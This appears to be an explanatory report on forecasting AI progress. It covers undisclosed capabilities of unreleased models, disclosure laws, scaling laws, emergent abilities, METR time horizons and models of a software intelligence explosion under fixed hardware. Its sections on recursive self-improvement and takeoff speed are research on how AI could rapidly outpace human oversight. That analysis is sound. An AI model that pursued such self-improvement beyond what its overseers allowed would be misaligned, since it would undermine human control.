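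In October 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic solved major open problems in mathematics and computer science. On 16 October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Anthropic reported later that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. On 26 October, OpenAI released its own refutation and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. Its models had found the proof on 18 October.

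The public therefore learned of the local smoothing proof eight days after its discovery, and of Anthropic's algorithm within about two weeks. These short delays are measured from discovery, so they do not show how long the models had existed or been capable of such work. The companies also chose to publish. A developer that found a better way to train AI, for example, might want to use it privately and would then have a reason to say nothing.

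People following the field had some warning. Earlier that month, on 6 October, OpenAI had published AI-generated algorithms for multiplying large numbers slightly faster than most experts thought possible. Observers could reasonably have expected more results in mathematics, but they couldn't test the unreleased models to see which problems they would solve next.

A company can also keep a model's capabilities secret by restricting access, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited it to selected organisations. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, given that month to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Lohn (2026) pointed out that China could not try the model and would have to steal it to learn its capabilities. Lohn added that AI companies were also tempting targets because they held lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic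 released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, about two months after the announcement.

A project is more likely to surprise outsiders by keeping a model's abilities secret than by hiding a data centre. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power the leading companies have and roughly how large a model they could train. They know much less about what the newest models can do, especially when the improvement comes from a better method.

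### What developers have to disclose

Under current rules, governments get some information about unreleased models, but the public gets very little. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can come before training ends, since a company usually knows in advance how much computing it has set aside. However, the Act mainly covers models put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps entirely for internal research.

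California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and the state does not have to make them public. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

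A 100-day run on 10,000 H100s would use about 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. A start-up that used 50,000 chips would exceed both, but it would not have to send California the summaries about internal use unless its revenue was above $500 million.

A 2023 federal executive order required US developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. Auditors might learn about unreleased models, but agreeing to hire them does not by itself require anyone to tell the public.

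Even the reports that governments receive may come too late to give much warning. A company that reports to California every three months could train a model, use it to make an important discovery and publish the result before its next summary is due.

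## What small experiments reveal about a full-scale run

Developers can't afford to test every idea at full scale, since renting the hardware for a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $3.5 billion at late-2026 prices. They try an idea on much smaller models first and use the results to estimate how it would do in a large run. These tests can show a project that is short of hardware whether its design is worth paying for, and they give its staff some warning of what the full run will produce.

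### Scaling laws

Most of these estimates concern *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each prediction, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A loss of 2.19 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 11 per cent.

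A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss to training compute, *C*. A common version is:

**loss = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c***

Developers estimate the constants *a*, *b* and *c* from small runs. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The last term, *c*, is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run, because no model can predict every word of a text.

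Suppose a developer trains three small models and gets these results, which are invented:

| Training compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.70 | |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.19 | 0.21 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss about 70 per cent as much as the previous one did. If this pattern continues for four more tenfold increases, the loss falls by 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, reaching about 1.82 at 10²⁶ FLOP. In the formula, this means an exponent of about −0.154 and a floor of 1.7.

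The predicted loss depends heavily on the choice of formula. If the developer left out *c* and drew a simple power law through the first and last points, the exponent would be about −0.045 and the predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 1.44, well below the floor. Yet the two curves differ by only about 0.03 at the middle point, which a careless developer could mistake for noise. In the survey of published scaling laws in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all the studies that fit a simple power law get an exponent of about −0.05, while a well-known law with a floor has −0.154. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the result also depends on which runs the researchers include.

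According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula with a floor to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI used the fit to predict the model's final loss on a collection of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest of the small models took about 2×10²¹, which 100 H100s could do in 15 hours.

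OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of a programming test, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were fairly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

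Developers have since got better at predicting test scores. For Llama 3.1, Meta used runs of up to 10²² FLOP to predict how much probability the full model would give to the correct answers in a set of school science questions. It then converted that probability into a predicted score, partly by using results from older models. The full run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs, and the model scored only slightly higher than predicted.

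Small runs have also misled people. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used them to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and they favoured model size. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase both equally, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan tested and diverge only in larger runs.

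A scaling law for text prediction also leaves out much of what developers now do, such as reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) showed that results from the first half of such a run could predict those of the second half. That is useful, but it is a much shorter extrapolation than the ten-thousandfold one for GPT-4.

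### How much hardware it takes to find an idea

If new methods worked only in very large runs, only the owners of large clusters could discover them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each one, it estimates the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them.

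*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates that about half of them could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. All the models in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day.

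Nine of the innovations used negligible compute. They were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers did not need to train a whole model to check that the results were still correct. Some still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount required rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2026, but far more than most university laboratories could afford.

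Finding these ideas took more compute than Barnett's totals show, because he could count only published experiments. The totals leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that each idea built on, most of the later tests that confirmed it in larger models, and whatever the leading companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with less hardware might have found the same ideas with smaller experiments. Barnett's results are good evidence that people can often invent a method with little compute, but weaker evidence that this is enough to find out how much the method is worth.

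### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much compute each algorithmic improvement saves at different scales, expressed as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs eight units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs two, the gain is fourfold.

Researchers trained models with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, adding or removing one improvement at a time. Most changes made since 2017 reduced the compute required by less than half, and by about the same factor at every size tested. The improvements also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

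By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. It was about eightfold at a loss that very small models can reach, 29-fold at a lower loss, and about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. The researchers extended the trend to a run of 1.3×10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage even for an early version of the transformer.

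Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements between 2012 and 2023 together gave a 3,360-fold gain at that scale. The transformer and the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law. Well-funded developers therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than small laboratories did.

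The largest figures depend on a long extrapolation from tiny models. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might reduce the gap.

Such a gain grows because the two methods have different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to *C*^−0.08 with an old method and *C*^−0.10 with a new one. To match the old method at compute *C*, the new one needs an amount proportional to *C*^0.8, so the gain is proportional to *C*^0.2. If the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain grows like this:

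| Compute with the old method | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | None |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 6-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16-fold |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63-fold |

A team that tested the new method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would see no reason to continue. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse than the old one in small models but better in large ones. A sensible team would train models of several sizes and compare how quickly each method improves with scale, but small errors in the estimated exponents would greatly change the predicted gain. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the gain would be only tenfold if the new method's true exponent were −0.09 instead of −0.10, and nearly 300-fold if it were −0.11.

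A cheap idea could therefore go undervalued until a rich developer tried it in a large run. This is one way hardware could cause a sudden jump. The jump would be smaller if developers increased the size of their runs in steps, because each step would reveal part of the gain. A developer that went straight from a tiny model to an enormous one would be more likely to be surprised by the result, but would also take a large financial risk on very little evidence.

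Scale-dependent methods also limit how much a new idea can achieve without enough hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A sudden algorithmic advance would then have limited effect until the developer obtained more chips.

### From loss to abilities

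Even a developer who can predict the loss accurately may not know what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects cases where small models failed a test almost completely and larger ones suddenly began to pass. GPT-3, for example, could hardly do multi-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP. The paper calls an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores.

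Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the errors, the model improves steadily but its score does not:

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Wrong tokens | Complete answers correct |
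|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would usually score zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, or used much larger tests, many sudden jumps turned into smooth curves. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

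This explains a lot, but the jumps are still important. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters to users. The smooth curve mainly helps the developer, who can use it to predict the jump.

Later work has supported parts of both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. This helped predict when models without the extra training would acquire the ability, but only up to about four times more compute.

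The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far ahead such predictions hold. Developers can often forecast a score on an existing test, but they are much less able to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, or success at a long project where one mistake among hundreds of steps can spoil the result.

### Measured jumps in 2025 and 2026

Larger runs have not reliably produced large jumps in ability. ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had already completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's without a very large jump. Three results from 2026 look more like jumps.

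The growth of AI models' *time horizons* has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long its tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself is usually several times faster than the people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and in March 2025 it was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

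If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been about seven hours by then. Models were therefore roughly a year ahead of the old trend, although the change in tasks makes this comparison uncertain. The gain came over many releases, so it is better described as an acceleration than a single jump.

The choice of test can affect how large individual steps look. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 per cent, although the model was the same. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the change also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

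Forecasts are hard to check when the test tasks change, as happened with those of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 66. Cotra then guessed, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that the year would end above 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast, but it comes from newer, different tasks, so the later guess may still be right for the older kind.

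The acceleration seems more secure than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

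Better training methods probably explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR's results on open-ended work were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests designed by AI models useful, though newer models came closer to an acceptable standard than those from a year earlier. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, and no public figures separate the effect of better methods from the effect of extra chips.

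Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a single model that jumped ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen computer-security tests into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend measured since early 2025 in exploiting software flaws, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

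Some people saw no such lead. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which a security version of GPT-5.5 seemed just as powerful. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this kind of disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so those tests could not show the difference. The lead became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

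It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million of free use to organisations that looked for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

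Larger hardware may explain much of the model's lead in exploiting flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fitted the existing trend once its greater size was taken into account, and that the real change was that developers could increase size again. But if the early and final versions were the same size, further training must also have made a large difference, because the final version was much stronger. Anthropic has not said how much compute or what new methods went into that training.

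Part of the jump may also come from looking only at public models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump at Mythos. Progress looks faster throughout when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

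The largest gap between models released around the same time is on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

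A project counts towards the score only if the work passes a fixed standard, so twice the score does not mean twice the ability. As a rough illustration, suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve across projects. Raising the score from 2.5 to 21 per cent then takes an improvement of about 1.15 standard deviations, and raising it from 21 to 41.3 per cent takes about 0.59. Developers made the larger improvement in about a year, so at that rate Fable 5.2's lead would equal around six months of progress.

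The cause of the lead is unknown. Fable 5.2 may be a larger model than Opus 5.5, or its training may have suited freelance work better. Anthropic also ran it at a high effort setting, which lets a model use more computation on each task. The comparison did not include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about a week later, so the gap between the two companies may have been smaller by the end of the month.

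## Whether fixed hardware would slow AI that improves AI

A system that could do an AI researcher's job would end its developer's shortage of staff. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their chips could run far more copies of such a system, perhaps millions. But the copies would still have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work, and adding more copies wouldn't supply the chips those experiments need.

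In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software while hardware stays fixed. If the AI systems doing this research can't run enough experiments to sustain the acceleration, progress will speed up for a while and then depend on new chips again.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* in 2025. The paper describes three ways in which better AI could lead to still better AI.

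- **Software.** AI improves the algorithms, data and other methods that go into AI. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months, although developers can improve a finished model faster than that.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and make a stock of the chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots make more chips, and build the factories too. A new factory takes years.

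A loop accelerates if doubling the effort that goes into it more than doubles what comes out. Forethought gives very rough odds of this for each loop by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy available on Earth |

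The software loop, which is the fastest, is therefore also the most doubtful. It will probably start first, because software research is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on their own work. If it fades, AI could still accelerate its own progress through chips, but that would take longer and give suppliers and satellite observers more time to notice.

### Davidson's takeoff model

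Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Open Philanthropy published, simulates AI's effects on software, chips and budgets together to estimate how long AI would take to go from 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. The main quantity is:

**effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent**

Davidson guessed that covering all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as covering 20 per cent of them, but thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence was limited. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested a factor of about 100,000, while the relation between human brain size and IQ suggested about 100.

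The estimate of how long it would take to cover this distance came in stages:

1. Human effort and spending alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take around eight years.
2. A more careful treatment of investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to 12 years.
3. Letting AI take over research tasks along the way cut it to five. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles their output. Very large numbers of AIs could raise the gain to eightfold.
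4. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. The median was about three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than ten months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12 years.

In Davidson's model, compute limits experiments, and neither people nor AIs can fully replace it, just as workers cannot fully replace machinery in a factory. Davidson still expected less than a year to pass between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, because the new systems would increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold.

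Some of the model's inputs are now out of date, especially the rate of algorithmic progress, which Davidson set far too low. The model also fixed in advance how fast spending would rise once investors recognised AI's value. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead makes investment part of the simulated economy. Davidson and three co-authors found in a 2026 paper, summarised by Chan and colleagues, that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This work does not settle what happens if hardware stays fixed.

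### How much extra labour can do with the same chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

**output = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

- *Output* is the pace of software progress, with today's pace set at 1.
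- *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the research labour, whether human or AI. Both are also 1 today.
- α (alpha) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Davidson uses 0.5.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes. Below 0 they are *complements*, and a shortage of either one limits what the other can achieve.

Suppose *K* stays at 1 and ρ is negative. As labour *L* grows, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. With ρ at −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times.

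| Research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

These figures describe the pace before ideas become harder to find. Once labour has pushed progress close to its limit, each further discovery will need more experiments, and the pace will fall.

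Davidson treats α as less important than ρ, but α changes the limits a great deal. If a company spends efficiently, the weight of each input should match its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the limits drop from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6.

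### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the companies' response should show how readily they swap one for the other.

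The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the first version of their paper, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, the companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

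The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so it replaces the amount of research compute with the number of such experiments the compute could support. The estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

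The answers differ because the two inputs had opposite price trends. A unit of compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that it was replacing researchers' work, but if it was getting more expensive, this suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

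Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, even though this number is the input the second version is meant to study. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version's elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

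The difference between the two versions still matters a lot. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and compute are complements, a software intelligence explosion requires each discovery to make later ones easier. If discoveries did that, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

### Would experiments be the bottleneck?

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that fixed hardware would probably slow AI that improves AI. Nobody had a good estimate of how easily labour can replace equipment in AI research, so Epoch AI looked at other industries, where the two are often complements. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.7, so ρ is about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion with the same elasticity would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

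Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varies about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey Davidson cites guessed that raising every colleague from the median employee's level to the best employee's would speed up progress sixfold. Estimates of ρ that cover longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies have time to reorganise around whatever is plentiful, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

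These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show what the right one is. Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible, because AI researchers could choose experiments better, stop bad ones early and make all the code more efficient. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. That range rests on his judgement of what unlimited labour could do, which nobody has measured.

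The most important disagreement is about the size of experiments. Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out, because the largest models benefit from the same improvement and experiments have to keep up with them. Davidson answers that the number of near-full-scale experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

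That is evidence that full-scale experiments are not strictly necessary. It is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because the total compute available for research grew enormously over the same years. Epoch AI has since found that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. But it also found that they ignored methods whose benefits grow with training compute, such as the transformer. If much of past progress came from a few such methods, researchers with fixed hardware might run out of them.

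Time could also be a bottleneck. Each new model takes months to train, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that better algorithms could keep shortening the runs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project also needs ways to divide up work and combine the results. These have usually kept pace with the number of researchers, but they might not if that number grew a thousandfold in a year.

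*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for larger speed-ups, using a thought experiment about a laboratory with today's compute but fewer researchers, who have less time to work. If we expect that laboratory to make much less progress, the paper argues, we should expect a laboratory with many fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more.

The formula shows why this doesn't necessarily follow. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, cutting labour 900-fold would slow progress about 190-fold, but raising it 900-fold would speed up progress less than fivefold. People can be right that today's researchers are essential and still be wrong about how much a vast number of extra researchers would add.

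### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after a company automates all its AI research. Each human researcher gives way to 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Compute stays constant. Three inputs largely determine the result:

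- Full automation first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- Each doubling of research labour then produces between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of software quality, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates if the figure is above 1.
- Software can improve between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold before it reaches its practical limits.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 40 per cent chance of three years of progress within four months. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in less than one year at about 20 per cent.

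The second input depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started with a measured value of 1.4 from image recognition. They raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements that the measurement had missed, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would be fixed and good ideas would become scarcer. Each adjustment is reasonable, but a small change to any of them could bring the result below 1.

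Chan and colleagues cite more recent estimates that put returns at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If those values held and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But if labour and compute each contribute half of research output, as Forethought's model assumes, the returns to labour alone would be about half as large, between 0.6 and 0.95. In that case, progress would slow after the first speed-up.

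The forecast also sets ρ at zero, so the model has no fixed limit on what labour can achieve. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so making three years of overall progress in one year through software alone would require software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. They give this a 60 per cent chance, but with ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5 it would be impossible, because software could improve at no more than 5.7 times its recent pace. With ρ at −0.2 it would be possible, though ten years of overall progress in one would take about 100,000 times today's research labour.

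Davidson is more cautious in a separate estimate that does allow for compute bottlenecks. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them on average than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had far more chips by then, so the increase does not show that AI can do more with the same hardware. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

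That August, new security rules forced OpenAI to cut the chips it used for one kind of training on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85 per cent of the freed capacity in the same week. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were harder to get than ideas.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Engineers there estimated in April that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave lower estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates tend to be too high. METR cites evidence that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

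Faster work has not clearly produced faster discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in publicly recorded improvements to algorithms up to August, which METR considered somewhat puzzling given the reported successes of AI tools. However, the public record would miss the many improvements that the companies keep secret.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without more hardware or staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition is:

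**return to research × research gain per point × 6.5 > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

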